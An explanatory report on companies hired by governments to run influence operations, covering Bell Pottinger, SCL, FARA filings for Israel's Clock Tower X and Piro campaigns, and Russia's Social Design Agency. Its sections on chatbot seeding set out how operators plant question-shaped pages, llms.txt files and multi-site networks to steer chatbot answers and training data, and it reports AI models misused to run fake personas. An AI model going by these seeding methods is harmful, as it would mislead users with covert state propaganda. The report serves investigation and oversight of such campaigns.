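# Companies hired for state influence operations: tracing them, regulating them and controlling their access to AI

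## How governments hire companies to influence opinion

An influence operation is an organised effort to change what a public believes or does. Governments have long run such operations through their own ministries, broadcasters and armed forces. Many also pay companies to do the work, including public-relations firms, advertising agencies, data-analysis companies and, in the last few years, start-ups that build on generative AI. Some of these jobs are done openly, under contracts that anyone can read. In others, the government uses a company partly to hide its own involvement. An operation that hides who is behind it is called covert.

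That definition is wide enough to include campaigns that nobody hides. Professional investigators often use a narrower one. The AI company Anthropic, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), reserves the term for efforts meant to deceive, distort or covertly influence, which makes sense for a company that needs grounds to ban a customer.

An influence operation can succeed by changing what people talk about, even if it persuades no one, so counting changed minds can miss the harm it does. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) describes how a Clemson University team followed fabricated stories about Ukraine's president from social media into Google searches. The stories came from a Russian campaign that researchers call Storm-1516. The team says such campaigns now rarely try to change beliefs and instead try to change the subject.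 In *Ingérences numériques étrangères* (Pédech, 2026), Anne-Sophie Dhiver, deputy head of Viginum, the French government service that watches for foreign digital interference, says much the same about pro-Russian operations.

### Open, undisclosed and covert

In open public diplomacy, a government speaks under its own name, for example through an embassy's posts or a tourism advertisement. The work is still open if an agency writes all of it, as long as the audience can tell who paid.

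In undisclosed paid promotion, real newspapers or influencers carry a message without disclosing the payment. In 2005 it came out that the Pentagon had used a contractor, the Lincoln Group, to get articles into Iraq's newspapers, and that some of these pieces ran as if they were impartial reporting. Other campaigns also invent the speakers, using inauthentic accounts, which are social media accounts that misrepresent who runs them. A campaign may have thousands of these accounts.

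A military contractor told reporters for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Fake news and false flags* (2016) that, in the trade, white material carries its maker's name, grey material carries no name, and black material carries a false one. These labels don't indicate whether the material is true. The Pentagon told the Bureau that everything one of its Iraq task forces put out was "truthful", while acknowledging that some of it did not name the coalition as its source. Material openly issued by a government can also be false, so an investigator has to check the source and the facts separately.

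Dhiver makes her own distinction between influence and interference. Under Viginum's definition, interference occurs when foreign actors deliberately spread false or misleading content on a massive scale, by artificial or automated means, and try to hide what they are doing. Dhiver said this does not cover allies of Donald Trump who openly back candidates in European elections, however influential they are.

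### From client to platform

A hired campaign usually passes through several hands:

1. The client is the government, party or company that pays for it.
2. The prime contractor is the firm that signs with the client. Where a contract is public, this is the name on it.
3. Subcontractors are the firms that the prime contractor pays to do part of the work, such as filming, translation or running accounts.
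4. The model provider develops an AI model and sells access to it, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do.
5. The social platform carries the result to an audience.

A vendor is any company that sells influence work or the tools for it, so prime contractors and subcontractors can both be vendors. An intermediary is any company between the client and the AI model, whether an agency, a subcontractor or a reseller of access to the model.

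Each party tends to see only those it deals with directly. Anthropic can sometimes see operators using its model to plan and write a campaign, but it can't follow the material once it is published. A platform usually first sees the campaign at that point, as posts and logins, and neither it nor Anthropic normally sees the contract with the government.

Attribution, which means showing who is behind a campaign, therefore requires identifying the accounts, the vendor and the client separately. Investigators often lack the evidence to identify the client. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France, and saw signs that one or more customers had a stake in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo. It could not establish who the customers were and found no evidence that any government directed the work. Viginum tentatively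 connected a 2026 campaign against a French party to the Israeli firm BlackCore but did not find a client.

Anyone can download the files of an open-weight AI model and run it beyond its maker's control, so an operator who uses one has no model provider watching. Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* that Iran, China and groups in Israel had built campaigns on freely available Chinese models, in most cases with the safeguards switched off.

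Influence campaigns can gain an audience through chatbots, because people now ask chatbots questions they once put to a search engine. Chatbot seeding means publishing web content so that AI chatbots will find and repeat it. Chatbots also repeat falsehoods that may have been aimed at people rather than chatbots. In October 2026, AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated false claims from a Russia-linked video about James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate in Texas, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

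### Why governments outsource

The most obvious reason governments hire companies is that they lack the skills themselves. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the transitional administration tried to explain the country's new legal framework to voters, but found that its own efforts were failing. Ian Tunnicliffe, who headed the panel that chose a contractor, told the Bureau that the bidding was hasty but competitive. A consortium led by Bell Pottinger, a London public-relations agency, won the $5.8 million contract in 2004.

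Companies can also hire faster than most government departments. Martin Wells, a freelance video editor, told the Bureau that Bell Pottinger interviewed him on a Friday in May 2006 and wanted him to fly to Baghdad the following Monday.

Saving money is a weaker reason to hire a company than it sounds, at least for a rich state. Bell Pottinger's work in Iraq cost more than $100 million a year. Cost savings are a stronger reason for a smaller client, because a vendor can rent out the same fake newsrooms repeatedly. LKM's network supported different political sides in different places, which Anthropic interprets as a sign that it worked for whoever paid.

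The law can be another reason to hire contractors. Glen Segell, who worked in an information operations task force in Iraq in 2006, said the military used contractors partly because it lacked the expertise and partly because it was operating in a legal "grey area". US law barred the government from aiming propaganda at Americans, but material made for Iraq could easily reach them. Segell thought it prudent for the military not to do all of the work itself.

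Deniability is a client's ability to disown a campaign without being disproved. Anthropic lists it among the things commercial vendors provide to their clients. When the work goes through a foreign subcontractor that buys AI access through a reseller, a ministry can plausibly claim that it knew nothing, and sometimes the claim will be true.

Governments also hire companies openly. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) draws on company websites, media reports and procurement records to document a large, established market of Chinese companies that monitor and manage public opinion. Most of these companies work on domestic opinion, and only some, including GoLaxy, have extended their work to Western social media. A public tender from a Chinese ministry is therefore poor evidence of a covert foreign campaign, just as a Pentagon contract with an advertising agency is.

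### Two cases from before generative AI

Bell Pottinger's work in Iraq is the best-documented early case in the West. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism examined army contracting records, federal procurement data and the firm's own filings, and found transactions worth $540 million between the Pentagon and the company from May 2007 to December 2011. At one point the firm had almost 300 British and Iraqi staff working on the project. Its former chairman, Lord Bell, confirmed that it had carried out a covert military operation. More than 40 firms were paid for media work in Iraq between 2006 and 2008.

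The payments to the firm are documented, but what it made is less certain. Wells, a former employee, described television commercials against al Qaeda, news items edited to look like the work of Arabic broadcasters, and fake al Qaeda videos on CDs, which US marines dropped during raids. He said a code on the discs sent back the internet address of any computer that played one. The account of the discs comes from him alone. The Pentagon confirmed the contract, and a US defence official confirmed that the firm had worked for the psychological operations task force that Wells named, but would not discuss intelligence methods. Lord Bell called the tracking "perfectly possible" and said he had been unaware of it. Key people from the unit deny any part in it.

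SCL Group, a British company that dates from 1990, sold similar services more widely. According to OCCRP's *Governments Have Failed to Learn from the Cambridge Analytica Scandal*, it spent almost two decades working for political parties in scores of countries and for the British and American militaries. In *A Response to Misstatements in Relation to Cambridge Analytica*, SCL's former director of research, Christopher Wylie, told the British Parliament that the company was a military contractor specialising in information operations, which use information as a weapon. According to papers he gave to a parliamentary committee, described in Silicon UK's *Cambridge Analytica Parent Worked For Ministry Of Defence*, the firm had routine access to secret British government information.

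The firm's government clients acknowledged the relationship when reporters asked. The US State Department confirmed a $500,000 contract and praised the firm's track record in a statement to Middle East Eye for *Cambridge Analytica whistleblower says firm worked for UK on Middle East projects*. The UK Ministry of Defence confirmed four past contracts.

Cambridge Analytica, SCL's subsidiary for election work, became notorious for its part in Donald Trump's 2016 campaign and for its use of Facebook data that a Cambridge academic had collected. The group shut down in May 2018. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020), investigated for three years and examined 700 terabytes of material. It found that the firm had bought huge amounts of commercially available personal data, mainly on American voters, and had built its models largely with off-the-shelf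 tools. It also found that some staff were worried about their leaders' public claims, and that the firm had no involvement in the UK's referendum on EU membership beyond some initial enquiries. Several senior figures declined to be interviewed.

The penalties had little to do with influence. SCL Elections paid an £18,000 fine for ignoring an enforcement notice about data, and one of its directors, Alexander Nix, was banned from running a company for seven years. SCL's use of off-the-shelf tools is a reason for caution about the claims in vendors' brochures today.

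It is hard to say how common such firms had become by then. The best available count is for 2020. *Industrialized Disinformation* (Bradshaw, Bailey and Howard, 2021) found private firms running social media manipulation for political actors in 48 countries that year, up from 9 in 2017, 21 in 2018 and 25 in 2019. It identified more than 65 such firms since 2018 and almost $60 million in spending on them since 2009. The research drew on news articles scored for credibility, existing studies, country case studies and expert review. For many countries, including India, Indonesia and the Philippines, it relied on reporting in English.

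So part of the rise may reflect more reporting by journalists. The spending figure is certainly a minimum, as the researchers acknowledge. Bell Pottinger's Pentagon contracts alone were worth nine times as much, though they paid for television and video work that a study of social media would not cover. The count also includes parties campaigning at home, so it does not show how many governments hired firms to influence people abroad.

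### What AI changed in the trade

Governments that hire influence companies are also looking at AI. Biddle (2025), in *Pentagon Document*, reported that the United States was interested in acquiring machine-learning technology to run AI-generated propaganda campaigns overseas. The work that Anthropic found on its own service shows most clearly what AI can do for a vendor.

Text in many languages was the first part of this work to become cheap to produce. LKM's sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and some were the same story rewritten with opposite political slants for different audiences. The articles carried the names of invented reporters. More than 250 commenting accounts, many with profile photographs of people who do not exist, supported the articles.

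Managing the personas takes a lot of work, and AI now does much of it. According to Anthropic, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, used Claude to build a platform aimed mainly at Malaysia. The platform ran about a thousand fake accounts, each of which behaved like an ordinary user for a while before it was used to influence opinion, and dashboards tracked likes and views. The platform also combined census and electoral data to choose messages on race, religion and royalty for each of the country's 222 parliamentary constituencies.

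Operators are beginning to use AI for conversation too. One cloned an activist's account to hold live exchanges with his contacts inside Iran. In the campaigns that Frenkel and colleagues describe, hundreds of AI agents, programs that can operate software on their own, opened accounts on Instagram, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts. A Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic also used Claude for office work, having it draft employment contracts, write the criteria for scoring its staff's articles and recommend which employees to keep or fire.

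Producing more content has not reliably brought more readers. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a study for the network-analysis company Graphika, compared well-documented campaigns and found that AI had made them faster and larger, but that the material was still poor and the real audiences still small. Most of the content that Anthropic found also drew little or no authentic engagement, and it spread most widely when state broadcasters carried it. Eleven months after the Graphika study, *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) argued that AI can raise quality as well as quantity, but left open whether the campaigns change public opinion.

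People also disagree about how much AI runs these operations on its own, partly because they mean different things by autonomy. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) distinguish true swarms, in which many agents coordinate, persist and adapt, from AI-assisted writing and centrally managed networks of fake personas. They see no clear evidence yet of fully autonomous swarms at scale. The campaigns in the New York Times story come closest, and the reporters call them crude.

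### Who has to decide what

An investigator deciding who was responsible for an influence operation has to be exact about which of the three steps of attribution the evidence supports. Evidence that a firm in Istanbul ran the accounts, for example, does not by itself show that a government paid for them.

An official has to decide which measure applies. A disclosure law may be enough, such as the US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which requires those who do political work for foreign clients to register and file their contracts. Sanctions and prosecution are more severe. Export controls restrict a vendor's supplies by requiring a state licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad or to listed recipients. These measures require different kinds of proof, and there is a separate legal test for holding a state responsible for what a company did.

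AI companies usually have to decide whether to approve a customer with very little evidence and before anyone has publicly reported an influence operation. The applicant may well be a real agency with real clients. In two of Anthropic's cases, an advertising or marketing firm ran the operation alongside its ordinary business.

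## Reading a disclosed contract: Israel's campaigns in the United States

Since 2025 Israel's government has paid American companies tens of millions of dollars to improve its standing with the US public. The companies registered under FARA, so anyone can read their contracts on the Department of Justice's website. The largest known contract went to Clock Tower X LLC (registration number 7649) of Medina, Ohio. Its owner is Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign until Trump replaced him. Some of the company's work is aimed at people, through videos, text messages and advertisements, and some at chatbots.

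### What a FARA file contains

Under FARA, the registrant is the company that registers and the foreign principal is its client abroad. Exhibit A identifies the foreign principal, and Exhibit B describes the agreement, with the contract attached. A supplemental statement, due every six months, itemises money received and spent. Short forms name the individuals doing the work, and informational materials are copies of what the company sent to the public.

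Between 18 May and 2 August 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice index for Clock Tower X lists nearly 40 batches of informational materials and one new contract exhibit, which an investigator should open first.

The opening pages of Clock Tower X's *Exhibit B* (2026) give little detail. The company described the agreement as "Monthly fee for services" and its own work as "Activities consistent with the registration". Under political activities, it described a nationwide campaign against antisemitism. The sums are on the last page, which is an order from Havas Media Germany GmbH in Frankfurt, part of the French advertising group Havas. Every line of the order reads "Digital Advertising". Chatbots appear only in the first contract, from September 2025, so a reader who opened just the latest exhibit would miss them.

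Piro Inc., a New York media company that also works for Israel, gave fuller answers than Clock Tower X on the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exhibit A to Registration Statement* (2026). Piro named Havas Media Germany as acting for LaPam, the Israeli government's advertising agency, ticked the box for a foreign government, and listed the two officials it dealt with, Eran Shayovitch and Guy Getz. Clock Tower X's June exhibit gives only "HAVAS Media Network" as the foreign principal and mentions Israel further down. Both signatories swore to the contents under penalty of perjury, so the forms are strong evidence for the last step of attribution, linking the vendor to its client.

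The dates on the forms are also worth checking, because an agent must register within ten days of becoming one and before starting work. According to YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan* (2026), Clock Tower X signed with Havas on 8 September 2025 and registered on 18 September. Piro's agreement is dated 30 April 2026, and its exhibits reached the department on 2 June. That gap does not prove a breach, because Havas's order made all dates subject to later approval, and Piro declared that it had done no registrable work and received no money before registering.

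### How $6 million became $46.5 million

Clock Tower X's first contract was worth $6 million, according to Axios' *Former Trump campaign manager registers to advocate for Israel*. Sludge's *Israel’s New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (2025) breaks this down as $1.5 million a month for four months. In return, the company promised at least 100 pieces of content, 5,000 variants of them and 50 million paid impressions (displays of an advertisement) each month, at under $2 per thousand impressions. The impressions would therefore cost less than $100,000 a month, under a fifteenth of what Havas was paying.

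A December update raised the contract to $9 million, according to Shaw's *How Trump’s Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran* (2026). The extra $3 million was an advertising budget, according to the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites*. But The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026) reports that filings record payments of $15 million, in six instalments between October 2025 and March 2026. An investigator would want to find the amendment that authorised the other $6 million.

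The June exhibit, Havas's order dated 2 June 2026, lists seven monthly payments of $4.5 million for April to October, although April and May had already passed.

| Record | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First contract, September 2025 | 4 × $1.5 million | $6 million |
| After the December 2025 update | $6 million + $3 million | $9 million |
| Paid by 3 March 2026 | six instalments | $15 million |
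| Order of 2 June 2026 | 7 × $4.5 million | $31.5 million |
| Paid by March plus June order | $15 million + $31.5 million | $46.5 million |

The exhibit gives no total. The $46.5 million that newspapers report matches the last row exactly, so about a third had already been received and the rest was still scheduled in June. Only the supplemental statements for the later months can show whether Havas paid it all.

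Clock Tower X passed $13 million of the first $15 million to other firms, according to The Intercept's *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money*. SparkFire Technologies, an AI chatbot company, received $6 million for work connected to a text-message campaign. Portman Road Strategies, run by the Republican strategist Mike Shields, received just under $5 million for advertising, polling and consulting. More than $500,000 went to a subsidiary of Salem Media, the conservative broadcaster where Parscale is chief strategy officer. None of the firms answered The Intercept's questions.

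Shields also leads Convergence Media, where 14 of the 18 people on Clock Tower X's team work. An AI company that vetted only the company named on the contract would have learned nothing about SparkFire, the subcontractor that runs the AI conversations.

### What the filings leave out

Havas, the prime contractor, does not file under FARA because its German company counts as a foreign principal, and the law puts the duty to file on the agent in the United States. Havas's American subsidiary had to itemise what it received until it ended its registration on 31 October 2025, seven days after the first payment to Clock Tower X. Anyone who wants the total must now add up the contractors' separate filings. The Guardian did this for two of them and reached $24.9 million. It also searched LaPam's published procurement records and found no award to Havas covering the period, so the public evidence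 for these payments comes from the American filings.

Contractors can also leave gaps in what they disclose. Targeted Communications Global, another Havas subcontractor, received $9.9 million. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel targets X users, right-wing media with $2 million ad push* reports that the disclosures list two payments, totalling $750,000, to an unnamed consulting firm. The article also quotes the Daily Caller, a conservative news site that sold the campaign advertising space, as saying that its sales representative saw "LAPAM" as the buyer and did not know what that was.

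A contract also records what a company agreed to do, which may differ from what it did or was paid for. SKDK, a Democratic-aligned firm, had a $600,000 deal that included a "bot-based program" to amplify pro-Israel messages. After Sludge reported this, SKDK ended the contract and said it had done only media relations. It received $150,000. The Jerusalem Post points out that Piro's two work orders add up to $1 million but do not show that Havas paid that sum. Responsible Statecraft nevertheless wrote that Piro "has received" the $900,000 in the first order.

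### How chatbot seeding works

The first contract covers the work on chatbots in one line, which promises "deployment of websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". GPT is the type of AI model behind ChatGPT. The wording is clumsy, but Parscale confirmed to the Washington Examiner that his sites were meant to affect the answers people get from search engines and chatbots.

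In seeding, the operator guesses what people will ask, then writes pages that answer those questions in the client's favour, under headlines worded like the questions. Spreading the pages over several sites makes one client's view look like agreement among many sources. Clock Tower X set up at least 11 sites, each with its own identity, including Econora on trade, Justorium on law, Allyvia on the US–Israeli alliance and a fact-checking site called Fact Signal. The operator can also add an llms.txt file, which describes a site's contents for AI systems.

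The pages can then reach a chatbot's answer in two ways. Many chatbots search the web before replying, read a few of the pages they find, and summarise them, usually with links. A new page can affect answers this way within days, and the links show which pages the chatbot used. The slower way is through training. Automated programs copy the pages into large archives such as Common Crawl, and AI developers use text from these archives to train their next models. Nick Cleveland-Stout, who studies foreign influence at the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, told the Guardian that the training route worries him more, because a model that repeats its training data cites no source.

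Seven of Clock Tower X's sites appeared 294 times in Common Crawl's July 2026 index, a tiny number in an archive of billions of pages. Developers also filter such archives before using them. The material is available for training, but the entries aren't evidence that any model has learned from it.

The trade calls this work generative engine optimisation, which *Israel's flailing chatbot army* (Porath, 2026) describes as search-engine marketing adapted to chatbots. Ordinary businesses buy the same service to get chatbots to mention their products, so an AI company can't treat a customer's interest in it as a sign of propaganda.

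### The Hanover Institute

In August 2026 a website under the name Hanover Institute for Public Policy published 124 reports totaling more than 560,000 words in nine days, including 73 reports on 12 and 13 August. Piro had registered the site with the Justice Department as material it distributes for Israel. The Guardian could find no legal entity behind the institute, no address and no named staff. All but one of the headlines open with a question that someone might type into a chatbot, such as "Is Anti-Zionism Antisemitism?"

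The reports cite the World Bank, UN agencies and Amnesty International, and their slant comes from what they stress. Twenty of them note that no court has ruled on accusations of genocide or apartheid. One 2022 study of antisemitic comments on European media outlets' Facebook pages appears 454 times across 88 reports, including a report on land registration. Hanover Institute's *We Read the 36 Most-Watched Israel-Gaza Explainers* (2026), which Piro filed on 7 August, is dated 26 June, although the site seems to have gone live only in August.

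The evidence that AI wrote most of the reports is good but incomplete. Responsible Statecraft ran 12 randomly chosen reports through GPTZero, an AI-writing detector, which flagged 11 with high confidence and one with moderate confidence. Such detectors make mistakes, and 12 is a small sample. But the pace of publication also suggests AI authorship, since a human staff would struggle to write 354,000 words of sourced research in two days.

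Two separate records provide evidence of the link to chatbots. The Guardian archived the site's original llms.txt file and found that it was the standard file of Res, a company that helps clients get cited by chatbots. Res's founder, Hai Tran, had registered on 22 July as Piro's subcontractor for a flat fee of $50,000. The filings alone do not show that Tran worked on Hanover, as the Jerusalem Post notes, but together with the file they make it likely.

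### Whether chatbots used the material

Journalists have tested several times whether chatbots cite the campaign's sites, with mixed results. In the spring of 2026 the Washington Examiner could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite any Clock Tower X site. In July, Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) concluded that the campaign was working. In its tests, the AI search engine Perplexity answered "Yes" when asked whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States, with Allyvia as its top source. Microsoft Copilot also cited Parscale's sites.

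Tests in August of whether chatbots cite the Hanover reports also gave mixed results. ChatGPT cited them when Politico asked it neutral questions. When the Jerusalem Post asked whether the Israeli army was the most moral in the world, Perplexity relied heavily on Hanover, Claude and Gemini did not cite it, and Grok gave no sources.

These tests show that seeded pages can reach a chatbot's answer. They are weak evidence of how often that happens, because each covers only a few questions, which the reporters chose with the sites in mind. They also lack a comparison, so Perplexity might have answered "Yes" to closer military cooperation even if Allyvia had never existed. Parscale's team told Axios that it was "seeing success" but declined to provide data.

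Researchers have more systematic evidence on the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. For *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in August 2025, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues put 13 questions to four chatbots and collected 416 answers. About 5 percent repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to Pravda sites. Most of those references came in answers to narrow questions that reliable outlets had hardly covered. The researchers concluded that gaps in the available information, which the network was filling, explained the references better than successful manipulation did.

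An audit five months earlier had found a much higher rate. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, put 15 false claims that the network had spread to ten chatbots, each in three ways: as a neutral question, as a leading question, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread the claim. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33 percent of 450 answers. But NewsGuard counted repetitions regardless of where the chatbot had found the claim, and only 56 answers, or 12 percent, linked to Pravda articles. That 12 percent is the closest comparison to the later study's 8 percent, so the two results differ less than they first appear to.

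AI companies have since replaced the models in both studies, so the percentages may no longer hold. The explanation about gaps in coverage fits the Israeli tests, since few independent sites discuss whether to "enhance" military cooperation in those words, while thousands discuss the war in Gaza. If that explanation is right, vendors gain the most from seeding obscure questions and slogans, and model providers should check those first. Hanover's reports would also have little effect on the most disputed questions.

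### SparkFire's 45 percent

According to Ynet's *$45 million for AI text messages* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, SparkFire sent Americans millions of AI-written texts from senders called Emma, Sarah or John. The senders said they belonged to a group named "Friends for Peace" and asked about Iran or Israel. SparkFire's system analyses each exchange and uses it to tailor later messages, which often link to Parscale's sites and videos. The company claims a 45 percent conversion rate, which the Intercept took to suggest that almost half the recipients were persuaded.

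Marketers use "conversion" for any result they want, including a click or a reply, and they may count only the people who answered. Without SparkFire's definition, its list of recipients and a comparison group, the number can't show whether opinions changed.

Controlled experiments suggest that AI conversations can persuade people, but by smaller amounts. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had about 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the 2024 presidential candidates. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump one moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues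 with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. When they combined the most effective methods, views shifted by about 16 points. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

A 16-point shift on a scale does not mean that 16 percent of people were persuaded, and neither measure can be converted into SparkFire's figure. The volunteers in these studies had also agreed to the conversation. Someone who gets an unexpected text from "Emma" can delete it, so the effect across everyone who receives one is probably smaller than in the experiments. But even a small effect could matter to a client who can reach millions of people.

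### How Parscale and Israel describe the work

Parscale defends himself by saying he disclosed everything. He told the Washington Examiner that it had not "uncovered" anything, denied running a foreign influence campaign, and said he was correcting false claims by Iran. He considers it ethical to make sure accurate information appears in AI systems. Salem Media and Parscale say they do not pay hosts to say anything specific about Israel, though his original contract called for work on Salem's programming.

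Israel's foreign ministry says the state does not conduct "influence operations" in the United States and is careful to follow American law. The websites are an influence operation in the broad sense of the term, but each carries a label naming Israel. Piro's co-founder Daniel Rosenberg says the company's job was to put "accurate, sourced facts" on the record. The Hanover site earlier denied any outside funding but now says it is government-funded. It says it names no authors because the subject attracts harassment.

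A more serious allegation concerns influencers, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the contract, which is a matter of record. Ynet's *Israel hired Trump’s former digital guru to sway MAGA over Iran deal* (2026) summarises an investigation by Time magazine. After the United States and Iran reached a temporary ceasefire deal in June, a US official noticed conservative influencers posting nearly identical criticism of it. Three unnamed people familiar with Parscale's work told Time that influencers received suggested wording in private group chats and were paid according to their reach. Parscale "strongly denied" working against Trump's policy. One influencer, Eyal Yakoby, said he was paid to oppose antisemitism and never to promote a view he did not hold.

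Some Israeli officials regard the effort as a failure. One told Israeli reporters that the government had paid a lot of money and that things had only got worse. In polls, 60 percent of Americans held an unfavourable view of Israel by April 2026, up nearly 20 points since 2022. The polls can't show what the campaign achieved, since nobody knows where opinion would have stood without it, but they suggest that affecting some chatbots' answers has not been enough to turn opinion around.

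### Where the label disappears

FARA requires a label on the material itself, and how many people see the label depends on how the material reaches them. In April 2026 Clock Tower X (2026) sent an email under the name "The Truth about Iran". The message included a notice that it was distributed "on behalf of the State of Israel", which a recipient who read to the end would see. On the websites, the notice is at the foot of the page, and most of the sites draw only a few hundred visitors a month.

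A chatbot user usually sees neither. The Intercept points out that, to find the notice, the user would have to ask for the sources, open the link and scroll to the bottom. When Perplexity cited Allyvia, its answer did not indicate the Israeli government's role, which Allyvia's footer disclosed. If a model had learned the same text in training, the user would have no link to open.

Cleveland-Stout raised this with Perplexity and says the company replied that users could visit the website and judge it for themselves. Anthropic told the Washington Examiner that it reviews cases where Claude has shown users low-quality sources and tries to reduce them. In these responses, neither company committed to repeating the government's label in its AI's answers.

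ChatGPT did warn a user about Hanover in one of the Guardian's tests. When asked for the institute's new research, it linked to four reports and added that there was "significant controversy over who funds it and why it exists". It took the warning from the Quincy Institute's reporting, which was published after journalists had noticed the site. Clock Tower X's lesser-known sites had carried the legal notice for months, but there was little press coverage of them for a chatbot to find.

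## Reading leaked files and court records: Russia's Social Design Agency

People investigating the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow public-relations firm, have worked mostly from documents that its owners never meant to publish. These files describe the firm's work at length but contain much less about money than Clock Tower X's filings, which list exact sums and few details of the work.

SDA specialises in election campaigns. Its partner, Structura National Technology, is a web and software company in the next building. An FBI agent wrote in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024) that Ilya Gambashidze founded both companies, and that both companies' websites list the Russian parliament and interior ministry as clients.

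### How Doppelganger worked

Since 2022 the two firms have run a campaign that Western researchers call Doppelganger, because it copies real news sites. Its operators leased web addresses that resembled those of the Washington Post, Fox News, Der Spiegel and Le Monde, often changing only the ending. The US Treasury counted more than 60 imitation sites. The pages copied each outlet's layout and logo and ran false articles under the names and photographs of its real reporters. The menu links led to the genuine site.

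Only someone with a fake page's full address could open it. The home pages showed a blank screen or an error, and search engines generally did not list the sites. Readers arrived through paid advertisements or through links posted in comment threads by accounts posing as local residents. Because a search will probably miss such a site, an investigator needs the posts themselves or saved copies of the pages, for which the FBI used the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine.

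The operators bought Facebook advertisements through pages with names like "CNN California", sometimes paying with cards from US banks. Meta kept accepting the firm's advertising money after governments sanctioned the firm, according to Check First's *Influence by Design*, a study of leaked SDA files.

The non-profit ANO Dialog ran the other half of the campaign and created outlets that posed as independent media, such as Reliable Recent News. The French agency Viginum says Dialog works under the supervision of Russia's presidential administration and a Moscow city department. The same articles appeared on Dialog's outlets and on the cloned sites, which the FBI agent took as a sign that the two halves worked closely together.

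### What the affidavit proves

The September 2024 affidavit is a sworn statement supporting the seizure of 32 web addresses. It had to show only probable cause, meaning a reasonable basis for the seizure, and the accused had no chance to reply. The agent marks inferences with "I assess", and some of the quoted Russian comes from translation software. The strongest passages rest on records from companies such as Google, Meta and the sellers of web addresses.

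Those records tie the fake sites closely to SDA. The firm held a translation invoice from December 2023 listing six files, whose names matched articles on the fake Washington Post and Fox News sites. Browser cookies showed that someone had used one device for both an SDA employee's email account and the account of Journalisten Freikorps, one of the campaign's invented German outlets.

The payment trail was less conclusive. The operators leased many of the addresses with cryptocurrency, which the FBI traced to the exchange account of a man with Russian identity papers. He told US investigators that he moved money for people he had no direct contact with, and that he did not know where it came from. This was enough for the seizure, which required evidence that funds had come from abroad, but it did not show who had paid.

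Operators can replace a lost web address cheaply. On 26 July 2023, a week after Viginum published a report on Reliable Recent News, someone paid $42.90 to lease a new address for the site.

### What leaks and sanctions notices add

Journalists have reported on two large leaks from SDA. In September 2024, *Leaked Files from Putin's Troll Factory* (Laine and Morozova, 2024) described thousands of files from the firm's servers, which Delfi Estonia and several German newsrooms had obtained. The second leak, in 2026, was smaller. It came from a work platform that SDA and Kremlin staff shared, according to RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax*. Hackers appear to have been the source, according to JAMnews' *Leak reveals secret documents on Russia's hybrid attacks against Armenia*.

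Hackers can choose what to release and can mix forgeries with real files, so investigators have to check the documents against other evidence. The files from the first leak match those that the FBI published, which is some reassurance, but the FBI did not explain how it got its copies, and both sets may have the same origin. Public events are a better check. The second leak contained a hostile horoscope of Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, and a similar one had appeared on a news site that the files describe as the firm's.

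Sanctions notices are shorter than leaked files or court records and carry a government's authority, but they usually give the conclusion with little of the evidence. The European Union sanctioned SDA, Structura, Gambashidze and Dialog in July 2023. The United States sanctioned SDA, Structura, Gambashidze and Structura's head, Nikolai Tupikin, in March 2024. The US notice covers anyone who acted for the Russian government "directly or indirectly", which is too broad to show who gave an order. In May 2026 Britain added 49 people who worked for SDA, including writers, translators and video makers, which gives companies' compliance staff names to check.

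### Who gave the orders

Gambashidze's notes on at least 20 meetings at the presidential administration between April 2022 and April 2023 are the main evidence that the Kremlin was the client. He most carefully recorded the opinions of someone he called "SVK", the initials of Sergei Vladilenovich Kiriyenko, the administration's first deputy chief of staff. The agent inferred that SVK was Kiriyenko, an inference supported by the notes, which also call the man Sergey and show the others seeking his approval.

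In April 2022 SVK told the group that, to be effective, it should exaggerate and create a "nuclear psychosis". By July he was calling some aspect of the project "an impossible task", and the group, which had earlier persuaded him to cover five countries, chose to concentrate on Germany. The firm submitted articles to SVK's office, and Gambashidze noted that three had been "well received". Sofia Zakharova, an official who attended at least 13 of the meetings, passed on instructions. In January 2023 Gambashidze wrote that the participants had "reported to the President about the project". This is second-hand evidence that Vladimir Putin knew of the work, but it doesn't show that he ordered it.

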